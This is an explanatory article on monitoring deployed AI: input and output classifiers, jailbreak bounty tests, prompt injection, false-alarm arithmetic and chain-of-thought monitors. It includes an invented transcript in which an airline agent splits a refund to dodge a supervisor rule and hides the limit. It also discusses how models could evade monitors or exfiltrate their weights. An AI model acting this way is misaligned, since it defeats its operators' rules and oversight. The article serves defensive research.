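# Monitoring and intervention tools for deployed AI systems: inputs, outputs, chains of thought and internal activations

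## What can be monitored in a deployed AI system

Monitoring and intervention tools are programs that run alongside an AI model while people use it. They read some part of the model's inputs, internal computations or outputs, score that material for risk, and trigger a response when the score is high enough. The response may be a refusal, a pause or an alert to a member of staff. Companies that offer large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tools to address two problems. The first is *misuse*, in which a user seeks the model's help to cause harm, for instance with a phishing campaign. The second is *misalignment*, in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer or user did not intend. This happens especially with models that act through other software with little supervision.

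Online services were filtering text before language models existed, first with lists of banned words and later with toxicity classifiers, small models that score a comment for abusiveness. Neither works well against a polite request for something dangerous. From 2023 developers released guard models, language models that read a written policy and label a text safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard was an early one, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested more recent ones. From 2025 developers also began to monitor the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, and to run probes on live traffic. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as input. By October 2026 OpenAI was describing a system that uses both CoT monitoring and probes, according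 to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

### The path of a request

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service agent using a model that another company trained. The airline pays that developer for access, and the developer runs the model on a cloud company's machines. A passenger types a request to cancel Thursday's flight and refund the fare.

The airline's software places that message after a *system prompt*, which is standing instructions from the airline (such as "refunds above 500 euros need a supervisor"). The model receives both as one text. This is the earliest point at which a monitor can read anything, and it is where an input classifier runs.

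The model then processes the text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. One layer's activations are the input to the next, and the last layer's activations determine which token the model is likely to write next. A probe takes activations as its input, but a person would learn nothing from the numbers without further tools.

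The model then writes its chain of thought, in which it might work out that it has to look up the fare conditions first. After that it writes either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured command to another program such as the booking system. Pramod and colleagues describe an agent as a language model that the software calls repeatedly. Each time, the model receives the whole exchange so far and produces either text or a tool call, and the software adds the tool's result before the next round. One refund can therefore take several rounds, each adding text that the passenger did not write. The tool results may include an email or web page in which an attacker has planted an instruction, an attack known as *prompt injection*.

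The last two things that can be monitored are the final output, which an output classifier can check before the passenger sees it, and the stored log. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), a paper on agents for IT operations, describes software that records each agent's model calls and tool calls as steps of a trace, so that engineers can connect a wrong answer to the call or routing decision that produced it. Each agent writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow a request across agents has to join the logs first. These logs hold events and timings but not activations, so a probe has to run while the model runs, or someone has to feed the saved text through the model again.

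Who can read all this depends on who runs what. For the airline, the usual arrangement would be:

| Point | What it holds | Who can ordinarily read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The airline's standing instructions | Airline, developer |
| User input | The passenger's message and files | Passenger, airline, developer |
| Activations | Vectors for each token at each layer | Developer |
| Chain of thought | The model's written reasoning | Developer in full; airline and passenger only as far as the developer shows it |
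| Tool calls and results | Commands to other programs and their replies | Airline, developer; each tool's provider for its own service |
| Final output | The reply | Passenger, airline, developer |
| Stored logs | A record of the steps above | Whoever keeps them |

The cloud company is missing from the table because a firm that only supplies hardware usually sees computing loads, not conversations. If it serves the model itself, it takes the developer's place. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call the organisation that operates a system and serves it to users the *deployer*. They note that the deployer can in principle see every input but may choose not to store inputs, to protect users' privacy. The provider of an outside tool sees only what concerns its own service. The developer is better placed to monitor reasoning because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025)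 points out, developers can read an agent's intermediate steps, while outsiders have a limited view of agents. If the airline downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees nothing. The airline then controls every point in the table and can choose to run no monitor at all.

As a result, no party sees everything. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, collects complaints about this from three workshops and 87 papers. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the business customer watches and reports back. The customer may be unable to report because logs contain personal data that it cannot lawfully share without consent. The publication lists "Who monitors?" among the questions still open.

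### From a score to an action

A monitor produces a score, and an *intervention* is the action a person or program takes in response. Either can fail without the other. For example, an accurate monitor can't prevent harm if its alerts go unread over a weekend.

Pramod and colleagues break a monitor into its view (which part of the record it sees), its cadence (at which messages it gives a score) and its scoring function. Their monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and flag the conversation once the score reaches a chosen threshold. Possible interventions include logging the event, filtering or changing the content, and triggering a failsafe or a human override (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, second key update, November 2025).

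A monitor can run *synchronously*, holding back each output or action until it has been scored, or *asynchronously*, reviewing the record afterwards. Synchronous monitoring can stop harm, but it makes every user wait, and every false alarm interrupts someone's work. Asynchronous monitoring can use a larger model and more context, but it detects problems later. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI uses a model to review its internal coding agents' recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. That is too late to stop anything an agent did during the turn.

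How much a late flag matters depends on the harm, and Pramod and colleagues try to measure this. In one of their example records, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would be a guess that disrupts the work, and a flag at message 71 would be useless because nobody can recall the data. They therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the overall goal. In their prompt injection records, the median window is two messages long, which leaves little room for a delayed check.

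Misuse and misalignment need to be monitored at different points. A user who wants harm often has to ask for it, so the request is evidence. A model that departs from its instructions may do so after an innocent request, in which case the evidence is in its activations, its reasoning or its actions. Prompt injection fits neither category neatly, because the harm comes from a third party and the user is a victim. Pramod and colleagues count it as misuse, and their results show why the choice of monitoring point matters. They compared monitors that judge the agent's current action with monitors that judge the content of the conversation. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC), the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On prompt injection, the action-based monitors reached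 0.99 and the content-based ones 0.52. A language model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tools in these tests, and the researchers expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, but the test set-up is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

### Why safety training is not enough

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. Bengio and colleagues argue that this falls short because human ratings are inconsistent and incomplete, and because it is hard to specify the wanted behaviour precisely enough for every situation in which people will use the model. Developers also invent attacks and train the model to resist them, but attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourced study found more than 60,000 successful prompt injections.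 By developers' own figures, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

If the ten attempts were independent, a one-in-two chance overall would mean only about 7% per attempt. A model can therefore look fairly safe on any single request and still fail when someone keeps trying. The attackers' success rate has been falling slightly, and these models are now old, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still found that attackers succeed at a high rate.

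Misalignment is a second reason. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that "Alignment is not solved" and cites recent incidents, one of them during AISI's own testing, in which systems did not behave as intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm from models still in training, so it restricts what those models can access.

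The common answer is *defence-in-depth*: several imperfect safeguards in sequence, so that a harmful event has to get past all of them. Bengio and colleagues draw it as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and distinguish four layers:

1. Training interventions that limit unwanted behaviour early.
2. Deployment interventions, such as classifiers that make harmful outputs harder to obtain.
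3. Post-deployment tools, such as watermarks that help trace AI-generated content.
4. Society's own ability to resist and recover from harm.

The update discusses monitors of inputs, internal computations, chains of thought and outputs under the second layer, even though they work on deployed systems. It also mentions hardware monitoring, which can verify the conditions under which a model runs.

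Layered safeguards help only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. If a guard model and the model it protects were trained on similar data, the same odd phrasing may get past both. Bengio and colleagues add that attacks designed to break each layer in turn can defeat even a system with several. The relative importance of the layers also changes over time. OpenAI relies more on monitoring and *sandboxing*, running a model in a sealed-off environment, during training. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains wider access.

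### Rare harm and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a monitor works. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. All three change with the *threshold*, which is the score at which the monitor flags a case.

Take 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, which is about 1,000. Of some 1,095 flags only 95 are right, a precision of about 9%. Nothing is wrong with the monitor. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate on them swamps the true catches. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, gives the general formula. With *b* for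 the base rate (the share of cases that are harmful), *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

A lower threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. The middle row below is the monitor just described, and the other two are invented settings to show the direction:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful cases caught | False flags | Precision |
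|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | about 44% |

If a person spends five minutes on each flag, review takes about 91 hours at the middle setting and about 840 at the lower one, which catches four more cases. Pramod and colleagues therefore first set a limit on false positives, then measure how much harm a monitor catches within it. They allow flags on up to 10% of harmless records. That limit is reasonable for comparing monitors, but it would allow about 100,000 false flags in a million ordinary exchanges.

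Measurements on real detectors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to target 80% recall and an assumed attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the calculated precision was 0.004. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how rare attacks are.

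Precision also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the same 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 0.117 when all the harmless cases were plainly benign and 0.039 when all of them were hard cases. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless cases used to measure it.

A deployer can also influence the base rate by choosing what to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) observes that limiting checks to high-value decision points can raise the effective base rate, and with it the precision. The airline, for example, could check only the tool calls that pay out money and skip questions about baggage. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. More false alarms may be justified if each one leads to a callback before a large transfer than if each one blocks a routine call.

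## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Input and output classifiers score how likely a request or reply is to break a content policy. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 such systems, calls them the primary safeguard against misuse in deployed AI applications.

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it builds classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep Anthropic's model, Claude, from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

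### From a written policy to a threshold

The older way to build a classifier relies on human labels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers collect thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, because it never receives the policy. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain them whenever the policy changes.

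Sharma and colleagues have a language model write the examples instead. They start from a *constitution*, a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden side covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The allowed side includes common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of baking. It also includes counterfeiting money and phishing, which are crimes but are left to other safeguards because this classifier only screens for chemical weapons content.

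Next, a *helpful-only* model, which Anthropic has trained to answer every request, writes requests in each category and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, varying the system prompt, and imitating known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Each new example keeps its original label because its meaning hasn't changed. The researchers also add harmless requests that contractors collected, and use no customer conversations for this.

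The researchers then fine-tune an existing language model on these examples, training it further for this one task. Starting from a model without any safety training worked better. The researchers suspect that a safety-trained model still applies the standard of harm it learned in safety training, for instance by treating all talk of explosives as bad, when this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

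The last step is to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations
- at most 5% on single requests from WildChat
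- at most 5 points more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful

Including the examples generated from the *allowed* categories made the classifiers over 40% better at catching harm. The limits on false positives help to explain this odd result. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from nerve agents flags both, so it needs a higher threshold to stay within the limits, and it then misses more harm.

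Larger classifiers, more examples and more kinds of rewriting generally helped, but one addition to the training data did not. The researchers had a model invent new attacks along with harmless counterparts, and the counterparts were so close to the forbidden categories that they interfered with training. The later version of the system left them out.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

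An input classifier has the complete request, but an output classifier often has to judge an unfinished reply. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out that this happens because chat services show a reply while the model is still writing it.

Sharma and colleagues' output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the *whole* reply will be harmful, given the text so far. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. The classifier is a language model with one extra layer that turns its activations into a single number. It can reuse its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each token.

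For training, the researchers have only one label per reply, *y*, which is 1 if the reply as a whole is harmful and 0 if not. With *p*ₜ for the score after *t* tokens and *T* for the length of the reply, the classifier learns to minimise

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a score becomes more confidently wrong. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, is the usual training objective of a language model. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from what it learned in earlier training.

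In deployment, a single high score stops a reply, and the service can't undo this. A harmless reply of 600 tokens therefore gives the classifier 600 chances to stop it by mistake. To account for this, training gradually replaces *p*ₜ with the highest score so far, so that a false spike early in a harmless reply is penalized at every later token too.

An output classifier can also catch a harmful reply only after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and found that the system blocked 96.7% of them. For each reply that the output classifier caught, they kept only the text the user would have seen before the reply was stopped. A language model judged this text harmful in 1.17% of the attempts. During one test, a programming error also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

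Researchers disagree about how often a classifier should judge a reply. *SentGuard* (2026) scores the text at the end of each sentence, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning and lead to unstable decisions and frequent false positives. *NExT-Guard* (2026) similarly reports that Qwen3Guard, a widely tested guard model, can react to an isolated keyword and miss the context. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) checks every token but stops the reply only after *k* harmful ones. A service can set *k* to 1 to be strict, or higher to tolerate occasional false alarms, but a higher *k* lets the user see more text before the reply stops. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each token before the user sees it, and uses labels for whole replies to try to infer where the harm begins. The evidence for each approach comes mostly from the group that proposed it.

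Streaming also makes classifiers somewhat less accurate. Anthropic's classifiers did better when they answered in words than when they produced a number through the extra layer, but Anthropic still used the extra layer for outputs because it made streaming simpler.

The delay depends mostly on the size of the classifier. Waibl and colleagues measured how long each system took to score a complete text. The leading specialised classifier took 0.13 to 0.19 seconds. Nearly all the general-purpose language models took more than half a second, and the typical one was about five times slower than the typical specialised classifier. The two groups were about equally good at detecting harm, and the best systems in each caught 93% to 96% of harmful texts.

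Screening replies takes little compute. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens and the average reply was 607. If separate classifiers screen inputs and outputs, the output classifier processes only about 3% of the tokens, and most of the compute goes to processing long inputs a second time.

### Constitutional Classifiers under test

Anthropic built this system to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. It focused on these because a novice building a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't check the answers.

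Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. They assume that a novice using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers in place, the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, which lowers the average chance to 77% per step. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about 0.0002% (0.77⁵⁰). In practice the drop would be smaller, because a novice could ask again after a failed step.

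The first test used a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. About 183 people took an active part over two months. The researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is the source of Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000 hours".

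Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. The payouts may have limited participants' effort, because they were paid for answers with half that detail and had little reason to look for anything stronger.

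The bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A filter that refuses that much will also stop many attacks, so the result did not prove that a usable product could stop as many.

Anthropic then built an improved version with smaller classifiers, a much longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons and guarded a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The paper's test material included 5,681 attempts that used rewriting techniques absent from the training data, so the classifiers were not simply recognising training examples.

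To measure wrongful refusals, the researchers ran the improved system on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the rise was not statistically significant, but this is only mildly reassuring. The sample is too small to show whether the increase is real, and a rise of 0.38 points would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

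The researchers estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They used Anthropic's public prices per token and assumed that the service caches the classifiers' fixed instructions and scores complete replies. A deployed system that streams its replies might cost somewhat more or less.

Until then, people had attacked only the prototype, and the improved version had been through only automated tests. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a classifier-guarded Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

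Determined red-teamers have defeated classifiers of this kind, both in this demonstration and in later tests. Anthropic argues that the classifiers are meant to make attacks harder and expose attempts, and that the few jailbreaks that still work take far more effort to find. In ordinary use, it could also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness. During the demonstration, it left the classifiers unchanged, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory.

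Finding one clear universal jailbreak took hundreds of people and thousands of hours, which supports the claim about effort reasonably well. The claim about detection is harder to judge because the demonstration didn't test it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system that scores each reply together with the request. That system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic.

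### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

Anthropic's classifiers have a fixed policy. The constitution shapes their training data, so changing the rules means generating new data and retraining. The alternative is to give the classifier the policy along with the text each time it runs.

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that work this way. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The airline from the earlier example could write a rule against fake refund claims and apply it the same day. The developer can also read the reasoning to see why the model flagged something, although OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy.

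OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with their general-purpose originals, the larger GPT-5, and Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool they are based on. The first column below gives the share of texts that each model classified correctly under several policies at once. The other two give the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on two public test sets.

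| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column look poor partly because OpenAI counts a text as wrong if the model misjudges it under any one policy. If each text came with five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time. The specialised training raised scores on this test by 11 to 14 points over the original models, but on ToxicChat, GPT-5 did slightly better than both specialised models.

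OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a reasoning model, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning is slow and takes a lot of compute. In some launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total compute on safety reasoning. That would add about 19% to the compute used for everything else, not far from Anthropic's 23.7%, although OpenAI does not explain what the total includes. To save compute, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out the content worth reasoning about.

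There is independent evidence that a model can follow a written policy, at least for social media posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave general-purpose models Bluesky's rules. On randomly chosen posts, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. When given detailed rules and exceptions instead of short definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and agreed more closely with the human labels.

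In the same study, giving the models past moderation decisions instead of rules worked about equally well (0.59 for the best model) but made the open-weight models over six times slower.

A model may not use all of a detailed policy. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for justifications, one model never cited about half of the 177 rules. Not every guard model can follow a new policy, either. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general-purpose model it is based on scored 0.44, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap.

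Some models also combine features of the two designs. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts custom policies and makes reasoning optional. Its developers measured a time of about 33 milliseconds to classify a text. A trained classifier still seems the better choice for a narrow and dangerous subject where the rules rarely change. A run-time policy makes more sense where the rules keep changing or where nobody has enough examples to train on.

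### Where classifiers fall short

The hardest requests to classify are *dual-use* ones, where a student and a poisoner could want the same information and the text often contains nothing to tell them apart. Sharma and colleagues' improved system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which contains very difficult science questions. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Chemists are therefore affected much more than the average increase of 0.38 points suggests. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that part of the problem is a poor understanding of chemistry, but even a better classifier couldn't determine what the user intends to do with a correct answer.

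Published test scores tend to understate this difficulty. Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of their test set, so their detection rates of 93% to 96% apply to clear cases. Labeling errors can also distort scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that one standard English benchmark systematically labels harmless content as harmful, which makes a classifier appear to miss more harmful content than it does.

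Some filters also react more to the form of a request than to its content. Waibl and colleagues reworded harmless requests to resemble jailbreaks. Specialised jailbreak detectors typically flagged about 50% of them, compared with 14% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, catching 95% of the real attacks, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless requests. The model a service chooses for content moderation may therefore be the wrong one for detecting jailbreaks.

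A classifier also can judge only what it receives. If someone divides a harmful project into many small questions and asks them in separate conversations, each question may be harmless. Lowering the threshold does little to help, because the classifier is already judging each question correctly. The evidence exists only in the pattern across requests, so the service has to review each account's activity over time. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifier, which will catch some of these people but miss those whose questions never trigger it.

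Classifiers can also do worse in languages other than English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on conversations in ten African languages, using policies based on questions from local doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts. The table gives F1 scores for five of them.

| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in the African language |
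|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The two models that read the policy at run time did well in English, but lost 12 to 14 points when the conversation was in another language. Translating the policy as well lowered their scores further, and much further for the larger model, so it would be better to leave the policy in English for these two. PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, scored about the same throughout, but never high. The last three models work from fixed categories that don't match the test's policies, which probably explains part of their low scores.

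Machine translation may also explain some of the decline. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and discarded poor translations, but native speakers checked only samples in four of the languages. Some models also show the opposite pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested the models' own refusals, without separate classifiers, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. A service with users in many languages would have to measure missed harm and wrongful refusals separately for each language, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does, because an average over all languages can hide that a filter misses most of the harm in one language and refuses too much in another.

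## Monitors that read the chain of thought

Input and output classifiers can miss an agent that takes a harmless request, breaks a rule while carrying it out and then sends a polite reply, because no single message violates a content policy. Developers use chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors for cases like this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) defines a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and other relevant information, and flags interactions that look suspicious or harmful. About 40 researchers signed the paper, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

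### What the monitor receives and returns

The monitor is usually another language model with written instructions. It receives a transcript containing the task, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls with their results, and the final output.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) describes a small example in which researchers added a hint to a question and used a monitor to assess whether the hint had determined the model's answer. The monitor, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, received the question with the hint, the full chain of thought, the final answer and a short description of how the researchers insert hints. It judged whether the model would probably have chosen a different answer without the hint, returning a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1. The score lets the operator move the threshold later without running the monitor again.

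Companies that monitor their own agents ask broader questions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor looked for behaviour that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the model-based reviewer in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Monitors given broad questions can catch misbehaviour that nobody thought to list, but they have to work out what the agent was allowed to do, often from the transcript alone.

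Take the airline's customer-service agent again, with its rule that refunds above 500 euros need a supervisor. A passenger asks for 640 euros back on a return ticket. This transcript is invented:

| Step | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the fare conditions and the price of each flight. | Looks up the booking and finds two refundable flights at 320 euros each |
| 2 | 640 is over the limit, and no supervisor will answer before tomorrow. Two payments of 320 will go through without one. | Refunds 320 euros for the outbound flight |
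| 3 | Now the other half. I won't mention the limit. | Refunds 320 euros for the return flight |
| 4 | A short confirmation is enough. | Writes to the passenger that the money is on its way |

Someone who saw only the actions would find little to object to, because both flights are refundable and each payment is below the limit. A monitor might score these actions 2 out of 10 for suspicion, then 9 after reading steps 2 and 3. The agent could also have made the same payments by honest mistake, writing only that the booking system handles one flight at a time. The airline would then need to fix its instructions rather than investigate the agent.

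### Testing a monitor on labelled transcripts

To measure how well a monitor works, researchers need transcripts for which they already know the right answer. One method is to give an agent, alongside its ordinary work, a side task that it has to complete without the monitor detecting it. The researchers know which runs had a side task, so they don't have to guess the agent's intentions. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how risky they are, uses side tasks of this kind.

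Suppose 100 transcripts contain a completed side task and 100 do not, and the monitor flags 80 of the first group and 5 of the second. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The result here is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

Researchers also test how much the chain of thought helps a monitor. They run the same monitor on the same transcripts with and without the chain of thought and compare the results. Sometimes the monitor performs worse when it can read the reasoning.

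One weakness of side-task tests is that an agent instructed to misbehave may discuss the instruction openly, while a model that misbehaves for reasons of its own might be less explicit. Korbak and colleagues also point out that much of the risk may come from people or models that actively try to evade the monitor, so they suggest having a red team attack it during the test. They add that an operator can tolerate many false alarms if a flag merely makes the agent generate its next step again, which takes little compute.

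### Why a model would write down its intent

Korbak and colleagues explain why a reasoning model might write "I won't mention the limit" where its developer can read it. During reinforcement learning, the reward typically depends on the final answer and not directly on the reasoning, so training changes the reasoning only as far as that helps the model reach a rewarded answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. When an older kind of model thinks step by step only because a user asked it to, its reasoning is ordinary output, which training has pushed to look helpful and harmless.

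This explains why the reasoning can be candid, but monitoring also requires the relevant thoughts to be in the text. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model needs to reason in writing on hard tasks but may only tend to do so on others.

The argument for necessity is based on the transformer architecture, which nearly all leading language models use. While a transformer processes a token, information can't travel from a higher layer back to a lower one, so the model can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on each other before it has to produce a token. That token then enters at the lowest layer and the model can build on it, which lets the chain of thought serve as working memory.

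Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has 100 layers and completes one step per layer. A plan with 300 steps, each depending on the one before, would have to pass through written text at least twice. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing to use this text roughly as people use language, so people can normally understand it. They call this combination the *externalized reasoning property*: for sufficiently difficult tasks, the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default follow it.

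If a dangerous action requires this much reasoning, a monitor has a good chance of seeing some of the plan. Korbak and colleagues expect this to apply to many of the most severe risks, especially where a model has to plan ahead and avoid detection, for example to copy its own parameters out of the company.

The airline's agent needs hardly any reasoning to split a refund in two, so if it explains its plan anyway, it does so out of tendency rather than necessity. An incriminating sentence is still useful evidence, but a clean chain of thought would be weak evidence about the agent's intentions, since it could have split the refund without writing anything down. The tendency could also weaken if a model learned that someone monitors its reasoning, or if its developer rewarded it for reasoning more briefly.

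Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when a hard task requires a model to reason in text, only some of its reasoning has to appear there. The model could write down the innocent parts and compute the incriminating part in its activations. It could in principle also use words with meanings that people can't decode, although the researchers think current models mostly write in ordinary language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore uses separate checks for whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the output.

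It is also unclear whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. As people give agents more high-stakes work, a single careless command could do serious damage. More capable models may do longer reasoning in their activations, and new architectures could let them reason without words. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that CoT monitoring can create a false sense of safety, and recommend using it alongside other safeguards. They also don't recommend protecting the chain of thought in every case, because some forms of training on the reasoning might make models substantially safer.

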